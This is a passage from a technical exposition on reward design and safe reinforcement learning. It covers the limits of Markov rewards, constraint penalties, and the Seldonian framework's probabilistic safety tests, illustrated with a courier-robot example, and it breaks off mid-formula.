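In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether any reward, not only one built from the penalty formula, could express a given task. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal expected returns.

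They prove that some sets have no such reward. One example is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. Similarly, a company might want its delivery robot to leave every parcel at the front door or every parcel at the back, so that customers know where to look. If the robot chooses once in the morning and once in the afternoon, front-front and back-back are acceptable, but front-back and back-front are not.

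If the reward depends only on the time of day and the door, the returns of front-front and back-back have the same sum as those of front-back and back-front, because each pair of policies contains every combination of time and door exactly once. So the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues' result assumes a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation. They leave aside how a reward affects learning. They also consider only policies that never randomise, so their result does not cover the courier's need for a mixture.

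Many sets of acceptable policies have a suitable reward. For a single limit on collisions, a reward of −1 per collision is suitable because it ranks every policy within the limit above every policy outside it. The courier example is harder because it also requires a high return. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Real requirements are not random, so this result does not show how often designers would face the problem.

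Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can reproduce a task that combines several rewards only if the task amounts to adding those rewards together with fixed weights. This rules out, among other tasks, maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, as a constrained decision problem requires. The exceptions are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

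In the courier example, policies within the company's limit get better as p rises from 0 to 4/19, because the return increases. Beyond 4/19 they are unacceptable, and Skalse and Abate's version of the task ranks them lower the further they exceed the limit. A single reward cannot produce this ranking, because its expected return is a straight line in p and so cannot rise and then fall.

This theorem requires the single-reward problem to have the same situations, actions, probabilities and discount factor as the original, and its reward must put all policies in the right order, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate note that the task becomes easy if the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best. Such a reward exists for any policy that never randomises and depends only on the current situation.

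They still require the reward to rank all the policies in the right order, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. If training stops at the fifth-best policy, it matters whether the reward ranked the fifth-best above the sixth. This is a good reason when a robot is controlled by a neural network, but a weaker one when a courier has only two routes to choose from. A designer who wants the reward to favour one policy must also know which policy that is, and training is usually meant to find it.

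### When one reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a person's preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. It treats goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories. A single reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
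| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes their order |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on the event |

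The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a reward exists, but it might depend on the entire history. Adding the fifth guarantees a Markov reward. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary from one event to another. Bowling and colleagues have formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean.

Constrained decision problems can violate independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small artificial environment, but the courier example works just as well. The company prefers the slow route to the fast one because only the slow route is within the limit. It could also use either route on a fifth of trips and the slow route on the rest. If it uses the slow route for that fifth, every trip is slow and the return is still 8. If it uses the fast route, there are 0.0048 collisions per trip and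 the return is 8.4. Both options are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one that includes fast trips, a reversal that independence forbids.

To test continuity, let A be the best permitted mixture, with a return of 8.42 and exactly 0.005 collisions per trip. Let B be the slow route and C the fast route. The company prefers A to B and B to C. Adding even a few more fast trips to A pushes it over the limit and makes it worse than B, so no mixture of A and C leaves the company indifferent between that mixture and B.

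A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that the problem lies in these preferences, since the cutoff is artificial and slow trips do not make the fast ones safer. If the company could put a number on how bad a collision is, it could subtract that number from the reward for each collision and would not need a limit. Its preferences would then satisfy independence and continuity.

However, companies often can't say how heavily a collision should count in the reward, or should not decide it alone. A regulator may set the limit on collisions, and a town may agree to a maximum rate without agreeing on how to compare injuries with late parcels. Bowling and colleagues' theorem establishes which preferences a single reward can represent, but people need not have such preferences. A company that knows only its limit also can't derive a reward from the theorem.

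### Absolute priority for safety

Some people would put safety strictly first, so that no gain in return could justify any increase in risk. Return would matter only when choosing between equally safe policies. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose trip A delivers the parcel on time, trip B delivers it late, and trip C involves a collision, while A and B are certain to be free of collisions. A ranks above B, but a mixture of A with a one-in-a-billion chance of C ranks below B because it is riskier. The same is true for any chance of C, however small, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, although continuity requires that one exist.

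It does not violate independence. If one policy has fewer collisions than another, it still has fewer after both are mixed with the same third policy in the same proportion. The courier's limit can violate independence, because mixing can move a policy from one side of the limit to the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic order over all policies, unless the rewards are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites. The courier's original two routes are a case of exact opposites, because more fast trips always mean both a higher return and more collisions. Any weight above 105.3 therefore ranks all mixtures of the two routes in the same order as absolute priority would. With more routes, a large enough weight can often still pick the same best policy, even if it ranks some of the worse policies differently.

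Few robot operators could accept absolute priority in this strict sense. The courier would never leave the depot, because even the slow route carries some risk. A limit is less demanding because it lets the company pursue return as long as the risk stays below 0.005. Utility theory can accommodate absolute priority by dropping the continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues cite work from 1953 that did this and represented preferences with several numbers instead of one.

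### Describing the situation in more detail

Some of these failures disappear if the robot keeps a better record of what has happened. In the delivery example, suppose the robot's situation in the afternoon includes which door it used in the morning. A reward of 1 for using the same door again then makes front-front and back-back the best policies. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and co-authors later showed how adding information to the situation can resolve this kind of counterexample.

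The same idea works for a limit on the cost of each episode. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a method from 2024 in which the situation includes how much of a cost budget the robot has used. The method deducts nothing while the robot is within budget, then deducts λ times the entire cost so far at the step that exceeds it. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25, the first 25 unsafe steps bring no penalty, and the 26th brings a penalty of 26λ. This sudden penalty makes the value of a situation near the limit harder to learn.

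A record of one trip is not enough for the courier robot, because its limit applies to the average over many trips. The robot could count its trips in groups of nineteen, and the company could reward it for taking the fast route on the first four and the slow route on the other fifteen. The only optimal policy under that reward has the right average. However, the company would first have to solve the constrained problem to know that the robot should take the fast route on 4/19 of its trips.

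Other rewards work only in the environment for which a designer wrote them. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. A designer with a complete map could penalise entering any place with no way back, but on a different map those places would be elsewhere. They prove that no ordinary reward captures an instruction of this type in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks for which each of several environments has a suitable reward but no single reward suits them all.

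This matters for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works on real streets, because the instruction to keep a way back still applies there, but a list of dead ends does not.

### Penalties that keep the limit

A penalty can solve the courier's problem exactly if it applies only to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. Let w be the weight on this excess. The score of a policy is then

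$$8 + 2p - w \max\bigl(0,\ 0.001 + 0.019p - 0.005\bigr)$$

Up to p = 4/19 there is no penalty, so the score rises with p. Beyond that point, each further fast trip lowers the score if w is above 105.3. The best policy for any such w is the mixture with p = 4/19, so the company no longer needs to find an exact weight and can use any that is large enough.

As in the hiring example, the form of the penalty matters. With a penalty on the square of the excess, the best policy always goes slightly over the limit, and even a weight of 100,000 still gives an average of about 0.0055 collisions per trip. *CSPO* states that smooth penalties, such as squares, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight grows without bound. Under further conditions, some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit match it at a finite weight.

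*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) reports that one existing penalty method is provably equivalent to the constrained problem once the weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. The method does not give a suitable range for the weight, so a designer may still have to experiment. For the courier, the multiplier is the same 105.3 as before, which the company could calculate only because it knew both routes.

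This kind of penalty is not an ordinary reward, because it depends on a policy's average over many trips and cannot be calculated from a single trip. Its formula also includes the limit of 0.005. Ramirez and colleagues therefore exclude penalties on violations from their criticism and consider them a proper way to solve constrained problems.

### Objectives that people are willing to trade

Ordinary penalties are a good choice when people want to trade one thing for another. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for mild preferences and for quantities with no obvious threshold. For example, a courier company might prefer its robot to use less electricity without having a maximum in mind. The company can subtract the price of the electricity from the value of the delivery, since both are measured in money. Knox and colleagues also discuss money as a common unit for rewards in driving, although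 an injury is much harder to price than electricity.

If the company does not know how much return it would give up to avoid a collision, it can look at all the possible trade-offs. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Every mixture of the slow and fast routes is on the courier's frontier, because a higher return always comes with more collisions. If the company allows mixing, the side street is not on the frontier, because its return is 8.2 and a mixture with the same 0.004 collisions per trip has a return of about 8.3.

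Thomas and colleagues point out that someone must still choose a policy after finding the frontier. That person has to decide how many collisions a higher return is worth, which is the same decision as choosing λ. But seeing the consequences first makes the decision easier. A manager who cannot say whether λ should be 50 or 200 may have no trouble choosing between 5 and 20 collisions per thousand trips.

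A single application can include both aims that can be traded off and aims that can't. In Thomas and colleagues' example of insulin dosing, a treatment should keep blood sugar close to its ideal level while using little insulin, because high insulin levels have some long-term harms. A doctor can reasonably weigh these two aims against each other. Low blood sugar is far more dangerous, so Thomas and colleagues would not let an algorithm make it more common to improve on either aim.

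## The Seldonian formulation: constraining the learning algorithm

A limit on expected cost offers little protection if the algorithm misjudges which policies meet it. With only 100 test trips on the fast route, the courier company had about a 40 per cent chance of choosing a policy that broke its collision limit. The Seldonian formulation constrains the learning algorithm by letting the user cap the probability that it returns an unacceptable policy.

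### The optimisation problem

In their *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues define a Seldonian optimisation problem as

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\bigl(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the courier example |
|---|---|---|
| D | All the data the algorithm receives, including any random numbers it uses | The record of 100 test trips on the fast route |
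| a | A learning algorithm, which takes a data set and returns a policy | A rule for deciding, from that record, how often to use each route |
| 𝒜 | The algorithms the designer considers | All such rules |
| a(D) | The policy that the algorithm returns for the data D | For instance, "always slow" |
| f(a) | How well the algorithm does on the main objective | The expected return of the policies it returns, averaged over possible data sets |
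| g_i | A measure of behaviour that is positive when a policy is unacceptable | Average collisions per trip, minus 0.005 |
| δ_i | The largest allowed probability of returning a policy with positive g_i | 0.05 |
| n | The number of behavioural constraints | 1 |

Performance appears only in f, and each requirement has its own g and δ. A constrained Markov decision process also separates reward from cost, but its solution is a policy, while the solution to the Seldonian problem is the algorithm a designer should build.

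Comparing three algorithms for the courier shows the difference. As before, the company knows everything except the fast route's collision rate, which it has to estimate from 100 trips.

| What the algorithm does | Average return, f | Runs that return an unacceptable policy | Allowed if δ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the fast route whatever the data | 10 | 100% | No |
| Treats the estimate as exact and returns the best mixture within the limit | 8.70 | 40% | No |
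| Returns the slow route whatever the data | 8 | 0% | Yes |

The algorithm that treats its estimate as exact has a higher average return than the best permitted mixture, which earns 8.42. This is partly because of its mistakes, since in about 13 per cent of runs it records no collisions and sends the robot along the fast route every time.

An algorithm that always returns the slow route is safe in this town, but the designer of a general algorithm does not know the town, so the algorithm must learn from the data which policies are acceptable while keeping its probability of failure within δ. Thomas and colleagues note that finding the best such algorithm is generally intractable. They therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies all its behavioural constraints and only tries to achieve a high f, and quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee rests on approximate statistics.

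An algorithm can be Seldonian without guaranteeing much about its behaviour. One with no behavioural constraints qualifies trivially, and Thomas and colleagues accept that most existing learning algorithms could count as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian in this sense. Anyone assessing a "Seldonian" system therefore needs to know which g and δ it uses.

Under this formulation, a designer who knew both routes could also maximise f with an algorithm that returned the best permitted mixture for 95 per cent of data sets and the fast route for the other 5 per cent, giving an average return of 8.5. Real designers cannot plan such failures, because they do not know which policies are unacceptable. Still, a user should choose a δ that would be tolerable as the actual failure rate.

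When there are several requirements, each δ applies separately. If the company also limits how often the robot runs a red light, and sets δ to 0.05 for both limits, the chance that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks at least one of them can be as high as 0.10. To cap that combined chance at 0.05, the company can use a single g that equals 0 when a policy meets both limits and 1 otherwise.

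The designer chooses f and decides what kind of data and what range of requirements the algorithm can handle. The user later supplies a particular g and δ. This makes the designer's job harder, since the algorithm must work for requirements the designer has never seen. Thomas and colleagues think the designer should take on this difficulty, because a doctor or a courier company may understand the harm very well without being able to analyse the data.

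### From a minimum return to any requirement

The idea grew out of work on improving policies while limiting the risk of making them worse. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) presented a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose user chooses a minimum expected return and a probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. If it finds no policy that passes its test, it returns No Solution Found (NSF). One intended use was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, where a bad policy loses the business clicks and customers.

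In that work, the only possible requirement was a minimum return. If the courier company set the minimum at 8, the fast route, with a return of 10, would pass regardless of its collisions.

Thomas and colleagues' 2017 preprint replaced the minimum return with any measure g that the user chooses from a broad class. It also extended the approach to regression and introduced the name "Seldonian". The 2019 *Science* paper added classification and an interface where the user types a formula for unfair behaviour. For example, a university could limit the difference between the rates at which a program wrongly predicts low grades for men and for women. The 2015 requirement is the special case in which g is the minimum return minus the policy's expected return.

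Hari Seldon is a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov also invented three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Thomas and colleagues explain that these laws failed to control robots adequately in Seldon's universe because they made no allowance for probability, whereas the problem Seldon solved would probably have needed probabilistic constraints. They add that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm would be unable to act. The courier could not leave the depot under such a rule, and no finite number of trips without harm would prove that a route was harmless.

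### What δ measures

In the constraint, only the data set D is random. Once the algorithm has returned a policy, that policy is either acceptable or not.

If 1,000 companies in identical towns each collect their own data and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 should receive an unacceptable policy. If 50 receive the fast route and the rest receive the slow one, those 50 will have 20 collisions per thousand trips and the others will have one, so no company will have a collision on 5 per cent of its trips.

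The requirement can contain a probability of its own, which is easy to confuse with δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies tumours. A user might call the program acceptable if it mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one at most 0.1 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a program that exceeds this error rate. Lowering δ makes such a failure less likely but does not change the 0.1 per cent limit.

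δ also does not limit how bad a failure can be. A policy with 6 collisions per thousand trips and one with 60 count equally as unacceptable. A company worried about the worse case could add another constraint, such as at most 10 collisions per thousand trips with δ = 0.001.

Because a run that ends in NSF counts as acceptable, one cannot conclude from δ = 0.05 that a returned policy has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable. Suppose an algorithm returns a policy in only 10 per cent of runs. Half of those policies could be unacceptable and the algorithm would still satisfy δ = 0.05, because failures would make up 5 per cent of all runs. In a town where every available policy is unacceptable, every returned policy is a failure, however rarely the algorithm returns one.

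If a company runs the algorithm k times, the chance that at least one run returns an unacceptable policy can be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of 1. The 2015 paper gave this bound as 2δ for any number of runs, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kδ. If a company retrains its robot every month with δ = 0.05, the bound after a year is 0.6. If the runs were independent, the chance would be at most about 0.46, but runs that share data are not independent. To keep the bound for the year within 0.05, the company could set δ to about 0.004 for each run.

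### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

It may seem simpler to require that the chosen policy be acceptable with high probability. If S is the set of acceptable policies, one could look for the policy π with the highest expected return subject to

$$\Pr(\pi \in S) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Thomas and colleagues reject this constraint because nothing in it is random. The slow route is in S and the fast route is not, so the probability is 1 for the slow route and 0 for the fast one. Whether δ is 0.05 or 0.5, the constraint only requires the policy to be in S, which leaves the original problem that nobody knows which policies are in S.

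Each policy is either in S or not, even when the definition of S involves chance. For example, a company may define S as the policies with at most 0.005 collisions per trip. The 2017 preprint distinguishes the probability that a policy causes harm, which is a property of the policy, from the probability that an algorithm returns a harmful policy, which also depends on the data and on how the algorithm uses them.

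Another option is to require enough evidence for each policy. Let B(π ∈ S | D) be some measure of how strongly the data support the belief that π is acceptable. The constraint would then be

$$B(\pi \in S \mid D) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Thomas and colleagues have two objections. The set of permitted policies now changes with the data, although the designer's goal does not. More seriously, the policy that the algorithm returns can be unacceptable with a probability as high as

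$$\min\{1,\ \delta\,|\Theta|\}$$

where |Θ| is the number of candidate policies.

Suppose the company considers 20 new routes, all faster than the slow route and all over the collision limit. It tests each one, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, then picks the fastest route that passes. The company therefore picks an unacceptable route if any of the 20 passes. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the errors never coincide, the chances add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the company always picks an unacceptable route. The whole procedure is unreliable even though each test is as reliable as the company wanted, because the company chooses among the results.

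A robot controlled by a neural network has so many candidate policies that the bound is 1 for any practical δ, and so guarantees nothing. The Seldonian constraint avoids this because it applies to a(D), the policy that the algorithm returns after its search. An algorithm can satisfy it by, for example, choosing one candidate with part of the data and testing that candidate on the rest.

Thomas and colleagues direct this objection at measures of belief based on likelihoods or standard confidence bounds, and it does not apply to every measure. Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with the data. If those starting probabilities are right, a policy that has at least a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable given the data keeps that chance however the algorithm found it. But this guarantee is an average over the worlds the starting probabilities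 allow, and it fails if those probabilities are badly wrong. Thomas and colleagues mention a Bayesian version of their framework as a possible extension.

### Scoring histories instead of policies

A user can rarely write down g for a robot directly, because that would require knowing how each policy behaves. In reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues instead ask the user to score histories. The score is an auxiliary return, $r_i(H)$, which is separate from the ordinary return and lower for worse histories. The algorithm then uses

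$$g_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_i(H) \mid \pi_0] - \mathbb{E}[r_i(H) \mid \pi]$$

where π₀ is the baseline policy and H is a history. A policy is unacceptable if its average score is lower than the baseline's.

The simplest score is −1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The average score is then minus the probability of harm. For a courier that currently uses the slow route, the average is −0.001. The fast route's average is −0.02, so its g is −0.001 − (−0.02) = 0.019, and the route is unacceptable. The cycle path from the earlier example has a collision chance of 0.002, so its g is 0.001, and it is also unacceptable.

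To score a history, the user only has to recognise harm. The UMass researchers describe a medical researcher who marks the traces in which a person's blood sugar falls below a safe level, without needing to know which insulin pump settings cause the drops, since that depends on the person's metabolism. Similarly, a courier company can mark the trips on which its robot hit someone without knowing which numbers inside a neural network led to the collision. The algorithm uses the marked histories to estimate how often a new policy would cause harm.

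Scores can also reflect how serious the harm is, with −1 for a scrape and −20 for an injury, for example. This brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight, because a policy could cause one more injury if it avoided 20 scrapes. The company can avoid that trade-off by giving injuries and scrapes separate auxiliary returns, each with its own constraint.

The company can also use the same scores to set an absolute limit. If it replaces the baseline's average with −0.005, g becomes the probability that a trip has a collision, minus 0.005, and the cycle path would be acceptable. The framework permits either kind of constraint, although the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the *Science* paper uses the comparison with a baseline.

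### Harms outside the specification

A Seldonian algorithm controls only the behaviour that its user specifies. If the company limits collisions and nothing else, its robot may learn to wait on wheelchair ramps or crowd people off narrow pavements. Thomas and colleagues exclude from their framework both harms "that the user never considered" and the problem of giving machines human-like values. They intend the framework for cases where users knew what they wanted to prevent but had no effective way to specify it to the algorithm.

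This describes many of the earlier examples reasonably well, including the collision limit and the gap in grade predictions. It helps less with a system that acts in many different settings, where much of the danger may come from behaviour nobody listed. Some known harms can also go uncounted if the records do not show them. If a pedestrian falls while dodging the robot, its sensor data may not show the fall, and the company would then score that trip 0.

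A user can also identify the right harm but choose a poor measure of it. For insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues ask whether the requirement should cover all the time a person spends with low blood sugar or give more weight to severe episodes. They also ask whether a slight increase in mild episodes would be acceptable in return for much less high blood sugar, and who would define "slight" and "mild". They say practitioners must decide. The algorithm will enforce a bad measure as reliably as a good one, although a flexible interface makes the measure easy to change.

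Some requirements cannot be satisfied together. In the hiring example, the two groups cannot have both nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors. A Seldonian algorithm given both requirements should usually return NSF, which is better than returning a predictor that breaks one of them, as a plain penalty method would. But the user may not be able to tell whether the requirements conflict or the algorithm needs more data. Thomas and colleagues list explaining an NSF result as an open problem.

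### Harmful baselines and unsafe refusals

A relative requirement is weak when the baseline is harmful, as with a courier that already uses the fast route. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may mean only an improvement on a poor starting point, but they point out that the algorithm can do much better than the guarantee requires. In one simulation, the initial insulin settings caused both low and high blood sugar, and the algorithm found settings that reduced both. But the constraint would have allowed low blood sugar to stay as common as before, so that reduction came from the objective and the available policies.

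An absolute limit does not entirely solve this problem, because a policy that exceeds the limit may stay in use after the algorithm returns NSF. The formulation treats NSF as a possible solution and sets $g_i(\text{NSF}) \le 0$, so that it always counts as acceptable. (The 2017 preprint gave the condition as greater than 0, which would have made every NSF result a violation. The *Science* supplement has the corrected sign.) Suppose the courier uses the fast route, the company sets its limit at 0.005, and there are too few data to show that any new policy meets it. The algorithm returns NSF, which the formulation counts as a success, but the robot stays on the fast route and pedestrians continue to face four times the permitted collision rate.

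Thomas and colleagues say that NSF suits applications where it does not itself cause unacceptable behaviour, usually because an existing system can keep making the decisions. A courier company with a safe old policy loses only a possible improvement. But a hospital with no established dosing method must still decide on a dose for each patient when the algorithm returns NSF. They concede that their formulation may not be viable in such cases.

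Even with a good baseline and a well-chosen g, the guarantees depend on the future resembling the data. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and noted that advertisers often retrain their policies every day to keep up. Frequent retraining weakens the overall guarantee, because at δ = 0.05 the bound on the chance of at least one unacceptable policy reaches 1 after 20 runs. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package with a summary of later research, lists Seldonian methods for changing environments, for cities whose populations differ from those in the training data, and for data that someone has deliberately corrupted.

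## How a Seldonian algorithm selects and tests a policy

The Seldonian formulation states what a learning algorithm must guarantee, but not how to build one. In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues use a design for regression that many later algorithms share. For a policy, the steps are:

1. Divide the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test.
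3. Use D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. This is a number that the true g exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return NSF.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps, which form the safety test. An unacceptable candidate has a positive g, so it can pass only if the bound falls below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. A designer can use any search method in the second step because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was found.

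*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which proposes a different way to limit risk, points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. The safety test could check such a policy, because the test does not depend on where a candidate came from. But if the policy failed, the algorithm could only reject it, and a company that had bought a finished robot would have no usable policy for it.

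### Why the test needs its own data

Suppose the courier company has 20 policies, each with a true collision rate of 0.01, which is twice the limit. It tries each one on 100 trips. Each policy has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of completing its trips without a collision, so about seven of the 20 should have a clean record. The chance that at least one does is 99.99 per cent. If the company picks the policy with the best record, that policy will almost certainly have no recorded collisions, even though it breaks the limit.

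The clean record is misleading because the company used it to choose the policy. New trips do not have this problem. If the company tests the chosen policy on 598 further trips and accepts it only if none has a collision, the policy has about a 0.25 per cent chance of passing. The company will nearly always get NSF, which is correct because all 20 policies are unacceptable.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. A small D₁ makes it hard to find a good candidate, and a small D₂ makes it hard for that candidate to pass the test. Thomas and colleagues put 20 per cent of the data in D₁ and 80 per cent in D₂. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, compared three splits in a simulated product recommender. When users' interests stayed the same, an even split gave the largest improvement on the existing policy, 0.62. The improvement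 was 0.56 when a quarter of the data went to the test and 0.48 when three quarters did.

### Choosing a candidate that can pass

The acceptable policy with the highest return may be a poor candidate because it may be unlikely to pass the safety test. The side street from the earlier example has a collision chance of 0.004, which is within the limit, and its return of 8.2 is slightly higher than the slow route's. But it has only a 9 per cent chance of completing 598 trips without a collision, compared with 55 per cent for the slow route. If the search looked only for the best acceptable policy, it would choose the side street, and the algorithm would usually return NSF. With 50,000 test trips and a test that allows the appropriate number of collisions, the side street would pass about 95 per cent of the time and would be the better candidate.

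The search must therefore take the size of D₂ into account. In Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms, the search uses D₁ to predict the upper bound that the safety test will compute for each possible solution. If the predicted bound is within the limit, the solution's score is its accuracy on D₁. If not, it scores worse than any solution expected to pass, and its score gets worse as the predicted bound rises. The search so moves first towards solutions expected to pass, and then towards the more accurate ones among them.

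These predictions tend to be too optimistic, because the search favours solutions that look good on D₁ by chance. The version that uses Student's t-test, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of an average, compensates by doubling the predicted margin of error. The algorithm then chooses candidates further inside the limit than they need to be, but it returns NSF less often.

In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues found that a search with few histories still tended to choose policies that looked excellent on D₁ and then failed. One of their remedies was to consider only mixtures of the baseline policy and a new one. The algorithm sets the share of the new policy by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of D₁ and testing on it a choice made using the rest. With little data, the candidate stays close to the baseline.

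A poor search wastes data and computing time, but it does not weaken the guarantee. At worst, the algorithm returns NSF when a better search would have found an acceptable policy.

### Certifying the slow route

Suppose the slow route is the candidate and the company does not know the route's collision rate. With δ = 0.05, the test may pass a policy whose collision rate is above 0.005 at most 5 per cent of the time. The simplest exact test requires 598 trips without a collision, because 0.995 to the power of 598 is just under 0.05. The slow route has a true rate of 0.001, so it passes with probability 0.999 to the power of 598, or about 55 per cent. In the other 45 per cent of cases the company gets NSF, although the slow route's collision rate is a fifth of the limit.

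More data make this outcome less common. With 947 trips the test can allow one collision and still meet δ = 0.05, and the slow route passes about 76 per cent of the time. With 1,258 trips it can allow two, and the slow route passes about 87 per cent of the time. The company has to fix the number of trips in advance.

This exact binomial test works only when each trip counts as 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers any measure with a known range, such as a cost that depends on how serious a collision was. If each trip's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the average over m test trips is $\bar{c}$, the upper bound is

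$$U = \bar{c} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Even if no trip has a collision, the square root must fall to 0.005 before the route can pass, which takes 59,915 trips. If the observed rate is 0.001, it takes about 94,000. The inequality needs so many trips because it uses only the range of the costs, not how much they vary. An empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variation in the sample, and a common version needs 1,723 trips without a collision.

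Student's t-test assumes that the average of the sample follows a bell curve. Its upper bound is

$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the sample and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for large samples. If no trip has a collision, both the average and s are zero, and so is the bound. A robot could therefore pass after two clean trips, which the fast route would manage 96 per cent of the time.

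| Method | What it assumes about each trip's cost | Clean trips needed | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test | It is 0 or 1 | 598 | Seldonian |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | It lies between 0 and 1 | 1,723 | Seldonian |
| Hoeffding's inequality | It lies between 0 and 1 | 59,915 | Seldonian |
| Student's t-test | The average over trips follows a bell curve | 2 | Quasi-Seldonian |

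The problem persists with samples much larger than two trips, which any sensible analyst would consider too few for a t-test. With 598 trips, the t-test passes a route that has had either one collision or none, so a policy just over the limit passes about 20 per cent of the time, four times as often as δ allows. The size of the error depends on the data, so it cannot be inferred from the label "quasi-Seldonian".

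Thomas and colleagues accept approximate methods because exact ones can require more data than is available. They note that scientists routinely use approximate methods, even in high-risk medical research, but ask researchers to state the assumptions clearly. They argue that a researcher should not call an algorithm that uses a t-test Seldonian by assuming the averages are normally distributed, because in real problems this will be only roughly true. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies a safety test to language models, uses the t-test and gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

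The t-test can also be too conservative. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues computed 95 per cent lower bounds on the mean of a distribution with occasional very large values, repeating the simulation 100,000 times for samples of between 20 and 2,000. The t-test's bound was too high in fewer than 5 per cent of trials when samples were small, and its error rate approached 5 per cent as they grew. The error rate of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, stayed near 5 per cent throughout. An inequality designed for such data was so conservative that its bound was never too high.

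Those results do not apply to the courier. A small sample usually misses rare large values, so its average tends to be too low. This makes a lower bound on return cautious but an upper bound on collisions too optimistic. Bootstrapping does not help when the record has no collisions, because every resampled record also has none.

Some requirements need two bounds, as in the hiring example, where the gap between the two groups' average errors could favour either group. The regression algorithm pairs an applicant from one group with an applicant from the other, takes the difference between their prediction errors, and bounds the average difference in both directions. Each bound uses half of δ, so the chance that either is wrong is at most δ.

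### Estimating a new policy's cost from old records

The company could certify the slow route by driving it 598 times, but it may not want to run a possibly unsafe policy that often before the policy has passed the test. Importance sampling instead estimates the new policy's cost from histories that the baseline policy produced. It gives more weight to histories that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline would, and less to the others.

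Suppose the courier currently takes the fast route on 10 per cent of trips, chosen at random, and the company is considering 20 per cent. Each recorded fast trip gets a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each slow trip a weight of 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Among 10,000 recorded trips, the company should find about 1,000 fast trips with 20 collisions and 9,000 slow trips with 9. The weighted number of collisions is 20 × 2 + 9 × 0.89 = 48. Dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.0048 collisions per trip, which is the new policy's true rate, although the robot has never followed that policy.

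When an episode involves many decisions, the weight multiplies the ratios for all of them. For a new policy π, a baseline π₀ and m recorded histories, the estimated cost is

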